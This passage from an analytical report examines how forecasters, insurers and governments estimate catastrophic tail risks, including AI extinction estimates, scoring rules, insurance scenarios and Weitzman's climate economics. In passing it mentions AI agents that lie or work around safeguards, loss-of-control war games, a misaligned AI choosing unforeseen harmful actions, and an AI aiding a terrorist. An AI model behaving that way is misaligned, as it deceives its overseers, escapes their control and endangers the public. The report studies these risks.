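For 2050, the models' forecasts ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra). Even close agreement would have been weak evidence, because all four models came from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and could read the same web pages, including the expert panel's published answers. The institute's main reason for trusting the models is that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench, but a benchmark can only score forecasts whose outcomes become known.

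### Why scoring fails in the tail

The most common measure of a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives rain a 70 percent chance, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

Statisticians call this score "proper" because forecasters get the best expected result by stating the true probability. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected penalty for the error is (q − p)².

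This penalty is tiny for small probabilities. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent and someone forecasts 0.1 percent, the expected penalty is (0.001 − 0.01)² = 0.000081. Forecasting a 50.9 percent chance that a fair coin lands heads incurs the same penalty. But the catastrophe forecast understates the expected loss by a factor of ten.

The logarithmic score does better here. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it depends on ratios between probabilities. Forecasting 0.1 percent when the true probability is 1 percent lowers the expected score about as much as giving a fair coin a 58 percent chance of heads. A forecaster who gives an event no chance receives an infinite penalty if it happens.

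However, no score can make up for a lack of outcomes. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 comparable, independent events a 1 percent chance, another gives each a 0.1 percent chance, and none of the events happens. The probability of that result is 0.99^300, or 4.9 percent, if the first forecaster is right, and 0.999^300, or 74 percent, if the second is. The result is therefore about 15 times as likely if the second forecaster is right.

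Reaching the same odds between probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01 percent would take about 3,000 events, and between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, about 300,000. Possible catastrophes don't form large sets of independent, comparable events. The risks of nuclear war in 2030 and 2031 are not independent, because they depend on largely the same governments and weapons, and neither is very comparable to the risk of an engineered pandemic.

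Earthquake forecasters have more data and still struggle to tell a correct forecast from a wrong one. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) considered a region divided into 10,000 cells, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an earthquake. They compared the correct forecast with one that put the chance a third as high. The correct forecast implies about ten earthquakes and the other about three, but counts this small vary a lot by chance. An analyst using the Brier score would pick out the correct forecast only 21 percent of the time, and in almost all other cases would have to call the comparison undecided. With the logarithmic score, the analyst would pick out the correct forecast 30 percent of the time.

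The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give a more extreme example. Two forecasters always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each forecaster would have to make around 100 million forecasts before we could be 95 percent sure that the more accurate one had the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

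This claim is too strong, because the trillion is so large mainly as a result of the two forecasters answering different questions. Luck in who gets the easier ones then affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough with the Brier score, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true chance below 1 percent. Weather services or insurers might well collect that many, but there is no prospect of finding a thousand events comparable to human extinction or the loss of control over AI.

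A forecast of a disaster's size is also hard to assess, because its score may barely depend on the probabilities it gives to the most extreme outcomes. Adding a one-in-a-billion chance of a fat-tailed curve to a thin-tailed forecast of an epidemic's death toll barely changes the expected score, even though the fat-tailed curve then determines the probabilities of sufficiently large tolls. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that proper scores can miss arbitrarily large differences in the tail in this way. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) argues that there is no benefit in using such scores to decide whether a forecast has the right kind of tail.

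### Does skill at common questions carry over?

Forecasts of common events might identify good forecasters where rare events can't. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, cite growing evidence that forecasting skill is a stable trait, since people with accurate records tend to stay accurate. Their data come from a tournament on geopolitics, however, and the people who forecast geopolitics best may not be the best judges of extinction risk.

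The 2022 tournament provides a partial test, because 38 of its questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. More importantly, there was almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and how worried they were about long-term risks.

This evidence is weak, because there were only 38 questions and most of the participants were already good forecasters. Still, it does not so far help anyone settle the dispute over extinction by trusting the people with the best records.

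The questions about AI would have favored the specialists. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across this and three other tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists gave them 24.6 percent. The four results would favor the specialists by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they are not, because unexpectedly fast progress in AI would raise the scores on all four tests.

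The specialists did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Forecasters who are right about how fast AI improves could also still be wrong about whether it will kill people.

Individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Such a rule would score very well on catastrophes every year until one occurred, so a forecaster could score well on these questions without being able to foresee a catastrophe.

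Some researchers hope to avoid the long wait by scoring people on how well they predict each other's forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. However, this skill may only show that someone understands the other forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people could score well in future by repeating the tournament's medians, which are now public.

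### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that expert forecasts should not supply the missing probability, at least for AI. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic with a record of similar events, a theory that predicts the event, or a personal record of good forecasts. They think all three fail for human extinction from AI.

They reject the proposed reference classes, such as the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, because these are not evidence of whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They also contrast the theory available for AI with that for asteroids. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an impact larger than any on record because they have seen thousands of small ones and can use physics to estimate the damage from an asteroid's size. AI risk depends on technical progress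 and on how people govern it, and there is no tested theory of either.

The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's record, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a good record on other questions carries over to this one. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the tournament participants' explanations and found mostly the sort of speculation anyone might offer. The estimates varied accordingly, and even without the highest and lowest quarters, the specialists' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent.

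They object specifically to governments using such forecasts. A government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and someone's hunch is not one. They don't object to forecasting as research or to companies using it. Narayanan co-wrote the paper that launched the expert panel, which also forecasts things that are easier to check, such as AI's share of American electricity use in 2030.

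They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both points are reasonable. Their argument about the logarithmic score is less convincing. They argue that its harsh penalty for underestimates gives an unsure forecaster a reason to report the top of their range. But a forecaster who thinks 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 1 in 2,000. That is closer to the higher figure, but it is an honest summary of what the forecaster believes.

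Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers still forecast, but in words such as "negligible" or "unlikely", which readers interpret very differently. They also point out that forecasts can be useful without an obvious reference class. On Metaculus, a website where people forecast public questions, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and 70 percent by February 11, 2022. The invasion began on February 24.

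The Ukraine forecast is good evidence that one-off events can be forecast. But the forecasters had fresh news every day, a deadline about a year away, and a question from a field in which people have tested their forecasting skill. Forecasters of extinction by 2100 have none of these advantages. The point about vague words is stronger, although it supports giving a range at least as much as giving a single number. An expert who says "1 percent" but would not be surprised by 0.01 or 10 percent has left out the most useful information, which is how wide that range is.

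Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, accepts much of the criticism even though she is very worried about that risk. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court, which excludes some good evidence because strict rules make its conclusions more trustworthy. Arguments about superintelligence are speculative by this standard. They may still be right, since Svante Arrhenius's 1896 estimate of warming from carbon dioxide was also speculative, and anything like a scientific consensus took about eighty years to form. But she fears that letting governments act on speculation would more likely lead to vaccine bans than to careful AI rules.

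Cotra's disagreement is that AI may change too fast for research to keep up. The evaluation group METR found in a randomized trial that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. When researchers tried to repeat the experiment with tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to risk having to work without AI. Cotra therefore thinks waiting for the usual standard of proof could be fatal. She hopes researchers can establish smaller facts, such as how often AI agents lie or work around safeguards, fast enough for scientists to agree on technical standards.

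Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that nobody has shown any of these probabilities to be accurate, and Cotra doesn't claim otherwise. Her argument shows that doing nothing until the estimates improve is also a gamble. This raises the separate problem of how to decide what to do without an agreed probability.

### The "p(doom)" dispute

People in the AI industry use "p(doom)" for their estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. These estimates became front-page news in September 2026. On September 8, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about superintelligence, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance of this happening in the next ten years above 10 percent.

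This is at least five times the expert panel's median for 2050, even though the panel's question covered about 14 more years and included disasters that most of humanity would survive. Hubinger may know things that the panel doesn't, but readers can't tell from the number alone.

The figure's meaning changed as people repeated it. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) presented it as the risk without proper safeguards, a condition that was not in the sentence Hubinger posted. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted the post correctly but described it as a forecast for 2030, which shortened the period by more than half.

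It also isn't clear that people who give a probability of "doom" all mean the same event. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that the word may mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Scribner reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 10 to 25 percent chance of a "catastrophic outcome", while the institute's launch post for its dashboard gives his estimate as a 25 percent chance of human extinction. Scribner also lists figures of around 20 percent from Elon Musk and 99.99 percent from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

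Critics objected mainly to the authority a percentage seems to carry. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) argues that when the public hears "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job, they assume it is an expert estimate, even though no field has a record of predicting such events. *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) makes the same complaint. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess".

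The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to reassuring numbers. If the next ten years pass without extinction, that will favor a forecast of 0.1 percent over one of 10 percent by only 1.1 to 1. Hubinger did at least present his number as his personal view. Without the number, readers might have taken "AI could kill all humans" to mean a chance of one in a million or one in two.

The economist and columnist Harford (2026) writes in *The problem with P(doom)* that people often make such forecasts as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation. Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. Harford describes a computer manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't consider whether people would get it from the company's mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government could not work out from a correct p(doom)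 which kind of accident or attack to prevent.

To decide whether a precaution is worth its cost, a government also needs to know how much the precaution would lower the risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although he doesn't know how worried to be. He writes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The 0.1 percent is an assumption, and if the true reduction were a thousandth as large, the expected number would be about 8,000.

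## What hypothetical examples do analysts use in place of data?

Gowers's 0.1 percent is an invented number, but it still shows how much would be at stake if it were true. Analysts often invent the data they lack, then calculate with it as if it were real.

Some analysts invent an event and ask what it would cost. Every year, for example, the US government describes an imaginary terrorist attack to insurers and asks them to estimate the losses. Others invent an event and assign it a range of probabilities. The British government gives its pandemic scenario a 5 to 25 percent chance of happening within five years. Others invent only a probability. Ord and colleagues assumed a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if a safety report is flawed, and the economist Martin Weitzman assumed probabilities for extreme global warming.

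The most elaborate examples are full narratives, such as military war games, in which people make decisions and each event leads to the next. Carpenter and colleagues report that some cybersecurity specialists recommend a novel, *Ghost Fleet*, which imagines cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a future world war.

| What analysts invent | What they stipulate | What comes from evidence |
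|---|---|---|
| An event, to find its cost | The event and the damage it does | Who has insured what, and on what terms |
| An event with a likelihood band | How severe the event is | Records of similar events if there are any, otherwise expert judgment |
| A number | The number itself | The quantities it multiplies, such as the world's population |
| A full narrative | The order of events and most of the decisions | The technical and political background |

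Better evidence in the last column cannot make up for a bad guess in the middle one.

### An invented attack on real insurance policies

Insurers normally set prices by studying past claims, but terrorism has produced too few large losses for that, as the US Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) explains. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress required insurers to offer businesses terrorism coverage and promised that the government would share the largest losses. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance in the program. If the industry's losses reach $200 million in the year, the government pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above that deductible. The program covers at most $100 billion a year.

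To find out who would pay what, the Treasury has put an imaginary attack to insurers since 2017, as part of an annual survey known as the data call. The 2026 scenario is a combined physical and cyber attack on data centers in Ashburn, Virginia, which also shuts down a large cloud-computing provider. The form, the US Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), stipulates a great deal:

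- the date and place
- how much property the attack destroys at each distance
- what share of the workers in the area it kills or disables
- how fast the cloud services return (a quarter after 18 hours, half after 36, three quarters after three days and all of them after a week)

It even settles a legal question in advance by telling insurers that policy exclusions for critical infrastructure do not apply.

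Insurers then look up which customers are in the damaged area or depend on the cloud, and calculate what their policies would pay. The calculation uses real policies, deductibles and reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves), but the form has no question about how likely the attack is.

The hypothetical Ashburn attack would cause about $14.6 billion in insured losses, nearly $13 billion of it under cyber policies. The government would pay about $4.8 billion and later recover the money through surcharges on commercial policies. In the previous year's scenario, set in Newark, New Jersey, losses were only $1.5 billion. The government would have paid about $280 million, almost all of it to captive insurers, which companies set up to insure themselves. In the Ashburn scenario, every type of insurer would need federal money. The scenarios let the Treasury see how much its program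 would pay, and to which insurers, without knowing the probability of either attack.

The loss figures depend heavily on the stipulations. With the recovery schedule on the form, the average cloud service is down for 73.5 hours. If every service stayed down for the full week, the average outage would be 2.3 times as long, and if claims rose in proportion, the cyber losses would grow from about $13 billion to about $29 billion. (Limits on the policies would keep the real increase smaller.)

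The $14.6 billion is also a poor estimate of what one such attack would cost the country. On the form, each insurer has to assume that the failed cloud provider is the one whose failure would cost it the most. Insurers may therefore have chosen different providers, which would make the total too high for any single outage. The total is too low in other ways, because it omits small insurers, legal liability and uninsured losses. Liability claims made up an estimated 12 percent of the losses from September 11.

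The US Treasury also uses a computer model of cyberattacks that does give frequencies, for losses expected anywhere from once in 20 years to once in 1,000 years. The model simulates attacks thousands of times, but running more simulations only calculates more precisely what its assumptions imply, without adding any data to the short record of real cyber claims.

### The reasonable worst case

The British government assigns its hypothetical events a likelihood as well as an impact. Its *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July 2026, is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

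For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes. According to internal instructions released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario should be "challenging yet plausible", and officials must support it with material such as intelligence reports, data or historical precedent. The instructions say that officials use this kind of scenario for every risk to avoid comparing the best case of one with the worst case of another. Panels of experts from government, industry, charities and universities then challenge the results.

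According to the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), officials next estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once, within five years for accidents and natural hazards or within two years for deliberate attacks. For hazards such as severe weather, they use data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, and turn the result into a percentage. They then score both kinds of risk from 1 to 5.

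The table converts the bands in the 2026 edition into approximate yearly odds, assuming that the chance is the same every year.

| Score | Chance within the period | Yearly odds, hazards and accidents | Yearly odds, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 1 in 2,500 | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 1 in 500 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 to 1 in 40 |
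| 4 | 5–25% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 18 | 1 in 40 to 1 in 7 |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 1 in 18 | Above 1 in 7 |

The government uses the shorter period for attacks because those threats change faster, so a flood and a cyberattack with the same score are not equally likely in a given year. If each has a 2 percent chance within its period, the cyberattack is about two and a half times as likely that year.

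The impact score also runs from 1 to 5. Officials consider seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services, and base the score on the most severe consequences. In the 2023 edition, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*, the top score meant more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage.

The 2026 pandemic scenario assumes that an unknown disease makes up to half the population ill, or roughly 35 million people. It scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, but it isn't entirely clear what the likelihood refers to. The 2025 edition defines it as the chance of the worst-case scenario, whereas the UK government guide for 2026 refers to the chance of "a risk occurring". If there were a 20 percent chance of some pandemic within five years, and one pandemic in ten were as bad as the scenario, the first definition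 would give 2 percent and a score of 3, and the second would give 20 percent and a score of 4.

The scale is least informative for the worst catastrophes, because the lowest likelihood band has no floor and the highest impact band has no ceiling. If two disasters each have a yearly chance of 1 in 3,000, and one would kill 2,000 people and the other 20 million, both score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, even though their expected deaths differ by a factor of 10,000. The method also leaves out some of the most extreme cases, because officials discard them at the start.

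These are serious faults in a measure of tail risk, but the register's main purpose is to help people prepare. A hospital planner needs a case that is demanding but not so extreme that no preparation would help. The government also uses the scenarios to find consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power, and prepares for those whatever the cause. Editions before 2023 used a flu-like illness as the pandemic scenario. Since COVID-19, the government has begun to use several scenarios to assess a risk's impact.

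The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method for health hazards, stresses that its scenarios are not predictions of what is most likely to happen. It still estimates how likely each scenario is.

### Bank stress tests

Bank stress tests resemble the terrorism exercise more than the risk register. The US Federal Reserve describes an imaginary recession, with figures for unemployment, house prices and share prices, and calculates how much capital large banks would have left, based on their actual loans. As in the data call, the result doesn't depend on the probability of the event.

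But recessions have happened many times, so analysts can use past defaults to estimate how many borrowers will stop paying when unemployment rises. No comparable record links an attack on data centers to business losses across the country. A poor result on the stress test can also force a bank to hold more capital, while the Treasury uses insurers' answers to evaluate its program, and the British register has no pass mark.

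### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues propose multiplying the probability of an invented AI catastrophe by its cost, which none of these exercises does. Their method, which they call "dark speculation", includes disasters that nobody has yet described.

They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. History alone would eventually reveal the unimagined ones, but only by making them happen. The aim is to imagine them first:

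1. An agency, which could be a public body, an insurer or a nonprofit, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters (the people who decide which risks an insurer accepts and at what price) estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for disasters that have really occurred.
4. The agency combines all these figures into one estimate and publishes it with the story.
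5. It then writes another story and repeats the process.

Each story names the people and AI systems involved and links every event to the action that caused it. Ideally, it also includes at least one point where a different action would have prevented the disaster. In one example, a terrorist gets technical help from an AI system. The story shows that monitoring such requests and warning the security services could stop the attack, which is useful to know however likely the attack is.

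The underlying mathematics is a standard insurance model called a compound Poisson process. If N(t) catastrophes happen in t years and the losses are Z₁, Z₂ and so on, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

If catastrophes happen λ times a year on average and the mean loss is m, the expected loss is λm a year. The full model is a Lévy process, which adds a steady trend and small continuous fluctuations to these sudden jumps. The method estimates only the jumps, so it leaves out harm that builds up gradually. The British register similarly assesses the "evolving impact of artificial intelligence" separately, as a long-term risk.

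Carpenter and colleagues call their result the process-knowable risk estimate, which is the expected loss from observed catastrophes plus the expected loss from imagined ones. The following figures are invented.

| Catastrophe | Frequency | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kind that has already happened | 1 in 10 years | $500 million | $50 million |
| Imagined catastrophe A | 1 in 100 years | $2 billion | $20 million |
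| Imagined catastrophe B | 1 in 1,000 years | $50 billion | $50 million |
| Imagined catastrophe C | 1 in 10,000 years | $1 trillion | $100 million |
| Total | | | $220 million |

An analyst who looked only at history would put the expected loss at $50 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues allow for someone who does not speculate systematically but still notices some fraction π of the imagined risk. The shortfall is then

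(1 − π) × the expected loss from imagined catastrophes.

If π is 0.2, this analyst misses $136 million of the $170 million and estimates a total of $84 million. The paper calls this shortfall the analyst's "bias" and concludes that the unspeculative analyst underestimates the risk.

### Does it beat history alone?

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the paper measures the bias against its own estimate rather than the true risk. Suppose catastrophe C actually happens once in a million years, less often than the underwriters think. It then contributes $1 million a year instead of $100 million, and the true total is $121 million. The estimate of $220 million is $99 million too high, while the unspeculative analyst's $84 million is $37 million too low.

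Carpenter and colleagues admit that without a real catastrophe there is "no reality check", and they add a random error to the loss estimates to account for underwriters' mistakes. But they assume that this error averages out to zero, so it makes the estimates noisier without making them too high or too low overall. This excludes the most worrying possibility, that everyone is wrong in the same direction.

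Combining several stories about the same kind of catastrophe is also a problem. The paper adds their expected losses when it defines the imagined risk, but divides by the number of stories when it calculates the bias. Adding is right if the stories describe separate events, and averaging is closer to right if they describe the same event in different ways. If A, B and C were all stories about power failures, the sum would be $170 million and the average about $57 million. Analysts have to decide which stories overlap, and they have no record to check because the events are invented.

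The model assumes a finite mean loss. This is strictly true because losses on Earth have a ceiling, but if AI losses had an α below 1, like the epidemics Cirillo and Taleb studied, the mean would depend mostly on where that ceiling is. The paper's formulas for uncertainty also require a finite variance, which a power law without a ceiling has only if α is above 2.

In practice, an estimate based on a list of stories is always finite, but it can jump when someone writes a new one. Adding a catastrophe D that costs $100 trillion and happens once in 100,000 years raises the total from $220 million to $1.22 billion a year, even though nothing about the world has changed. Carpenter and colleagues would say the earlier figure was too low, which is true if the underwriters are right about D.

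The most doubtful part of the proposal is whether underwriters can judge such events. They are good at their work partly because claims expose their mistakes, but a catastrophe that has never occurred produces no claims. They can probably estimate an invented event's losses more reliably than its frequency, since they can check the losses against real buildings, payrolls and policies. The 2022 forecasting tournament also gives little reason to think that skill at ordinary questions carries over to such events.

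Carpenter and colleagues argue that keeping the writers and underwriters apart would guard against panic, since the underwriters could treat a frightening story skeptically and give it a low frequency. This seems wise, because people may become attached to a disaster they invent. However, their argument depends on the underwriters' errors getting smaller as the imagined disaster gets larger. The opposite seems more likely, because larger disasters resemble fewer past cases. Carpenter and colleagues also consider underwriters who are as anxious as the writers, in which case the analyst who ignored the story might do better.

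The more exactly a story specifies the place, time and damage, the easier it is to work out the loss, but the chance that a disaster will match every detail is practically zero. To give a meaningful frequency, underwriters have to decide which events count as similar, so they face the reference class problem again. The data call avoids this problem because it doesn't require a probability.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge several further limits:

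- Real attacks may come in clusters, for instance after someone discovers a new weakness, while the model treats each catastrophe as independent of the last. Clustering need not change the average loss, but it makes a ruinous year more likely.
- Criminals could learn from published stories, and a misaligned AI system might choose harmful actions that the stories don't cover. Some stories might therefore have to stay secret, which would make them harder to check.
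- A group that has imagined many catastrophes may become overconfident and underestimate those it has missed.

They also derive a rule for when to stop. The agency should pay for another round as long as the expected benefit exceeds the cost of writing and underwriting the story. Part of that benefit depends on the size of the next risk that nobody has imagined, which no one knows. They assume that expectations about this size stay stable, but concede that the assumption is easy to violate.

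The method still has an advantage over relying on history alone, where every unprecedented event has a frequency of zero. Even if the total is inaccurate, the method requires someone to write down a figure that others can dispute, and it can reveal precautions that are worth taking at almost any plausible probability.

### A federal exercise for AI

In August 2026, *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) made the proposal more concrete. It urged the US government to set up a version of the terrorism data call for catastrophic AI risk. Officials would write AI disaster scenarios every year, and insurers would estimate the losses.

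War games about AI already exist, including some about loss of control, but the people who run them rarely have the actuaries and data that insurers use to estimate total losses. The terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run, and since participation became mandatory in 2017, at least 90 percent of the relevant insurers have responded. Its scenarios can also expose weaknesses before a disaster happens. In one, an attack on nuclear power plants caused more than $240 billion in losses, over twice the program's annual limit.

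The insurance market Lloyd's of London has run its own disaster scenarios for decades, but only a government can require the whole industry to take part. In support of government involvement, Carpenter and colleagues point out that 57 firms took part in the Lloyd's exercises in 2023, while an estimate for the 2017 federal data call was more than 700. The difference is probably smaller for the scenarios themselves, because small insurers fill in other parts of the data call but do not have to answer the scenario question.

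The essay also argues that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. The existing data call cannot do this because insurers answering it must assume that the attack has happened. An AI version would also need to collect estimates of likelihood, as the earlier paper proposed, but nobody can check those estimates.

Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI catastrophes, unlike most terrorist attacks, could be global and set off further disasters, but they respond that much of the damage would be of a kind insurers already study. This is convincing for something like a cloud outage, since the same business-interruption policies may apply whether terrorists or a malfunctioning AI caused it, but much less convincing for the worst cases. If AI killed a tenth of humanity, most of the harm would be uninsured, and few insurers might survive to pay the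 claims.

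## What happens when an assumed tail enters a cost-benefit calculation?

A government deciding how much to spend on cutting greenhouse gas emissions would normally compare the cost with the damage it expects to prevent. Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that this comparison can fail for climate change, because the expected damage may depend mostly on extreme warming that nobody has observed. He assumes a 5 percent chance that the world eventually warms by more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He calls these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" and says they are not based on hard science.

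### From 22 studies to two round numbers

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, put it at 2 to 4.5°C but could not exclude much higher values. For each of the 22 studies behind that statement, Weitzman took the level that climate sensitivity had a 5 percent chance of exceeding. These levels averaged 7°C. From a glance at the studies' tails, he put the chance of more than 10°C at about 1 percent.

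He then allowed for carbon that warming itself could release, such as methane from thawing permafrost. With no feedbacks at all, a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause about 1.2°C of warming. With feedbacks of total strength g, the warming is

S = 1.2/(1 − g).

A sensitivity of 7°C corresponds to a g of 0.829. Research on ice cores suggested that released carbon adds about 0.067, which raises g to 0.896 and the warming to 11.5°C. The same addition raises a sensitivity of 10°C to 22.6°C. Weitzman rounded these results down to 10°C and 20°C. The extra feedback has a large effect at these sensitivities because 1 − g is already close to zero. It would raise a sensitivity of 3°C only to 3.6°C.

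Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects to the averaging because combining studies with partly independent evidence should narrow the uncertainty. If one laboratory measures something 10 times and another measures it 10,000 times, the average of their margins of error is more than 15 times as wide as the margin from all the measurements together. Weitzman (2009) had replied to Nordhaus's first criticism of the paper in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, saying that the 22 studies were different models, not repeated measurements from one model. He added that even a 2 percent chance of such high values would disturb him.

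Later assessments favor Nordhaus on this point. The IPCC's 2021 report, which combined several lines of evidence, gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C for climate sensitivity and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. That leaves roughly a 5 percent chance of a value above 5°C, whereas Weitzman gave the same chance to values above 7°C. Putting 5°C through his feedback formula gives 6.9°C, which could still be catastrophic but is far below the 11.5°C he used.

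### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's main argument, which doesn't depend on those figures, is about how little we can learn from limited data about the spread of possible outcomes. He called the result the "dismal theorem". In the version below, C is future consumption (what people have to live on after climate damage) as a multiple of today's.

1. Suppose that the natural logarithm of C follows a bell curve, and that we know its center but not its spread, s. We have to estimate s from n observations. However many we have, they leave some probability that s is much larger than our best estimate. With the priors Weitzman uses, that probability shrinks only like a power of s.
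2. To make a prediction, we average the bell curves for all possible values of s. The result is a Student-t distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails. If we know s, an outcome five standard deviations below the center has a chance of 1 in 3.5 million. If we estimate s from ten observations, using a standard prior, the chance is about 1 in 3,700. More data shrinks this gap, but the Student-t tail is always fatter far enough out.
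3. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. Economists often assume "constant relative risk aversion", which makes the value of an extra unit of consumption, or marginal utility, equal to C^(−η). If η (the Greek letter eta) is 2, an extra dollar is worth 4 times as much when consumption halves, and 10,000 times as much when it falls to a hundredth. This value has no upper limit as consumption approaches zero.
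4. Finally, we multiply marginal utility by probability and add up the results. If we know s, and the curve is centered on today's consumption, the expected marginal utility is e^(η²s²/2). When η is 2, this is 7.4 for a spread of 1, about 3,000 for a spread of 2, and about 66 million for a spread of 3. It grows so much faster than the probability of a large spread shrinks that the average over all spreads is infinite.

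Taken literally, an infinite value on future consumption means people today should give up almost everything to guarantee a little more of it. Weitzman did not recommend that. He took the infinity as a sign that data alone can never show the tail is safe to ignore, and he thought an economist who leaves it out should have to explain why.

The first step is questionable because it relies on a "noninformative" prior, like those that gave such different results for the contrast agent. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sees no good reason to think a climate parameter sets the spread of consumption growth the way the theorem requires.

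### The limit that decides the answer

Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption to get a finite result. He bases it on the "value of a statistical life", which measures how much consumption people give up to reduce their risk of death. Typical estimates are around 100 times a person's annual consumption. He needs the equivalent value for civilization, or for life on Earth, which he thinks is much higher but cannot estimate.

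Call this value V. When η is 2, the floor is 1/(1 + V) of today's consumption, or about 1 percent if V is 100 and 0.1 percent if V is 1,000. Now suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. Under Weitzman's assumptions, the share of consumption that people would give up to remove this risk is

0.005V/(1 + 0.005V).

That comes to 33 percent if V is 100, 83 percent if it is 1,000 (Weitzman's own example), and 98 percent if it is 10,000. The probability is the same in each case, so the answer changes only because of V, which nobody knows how to measure.

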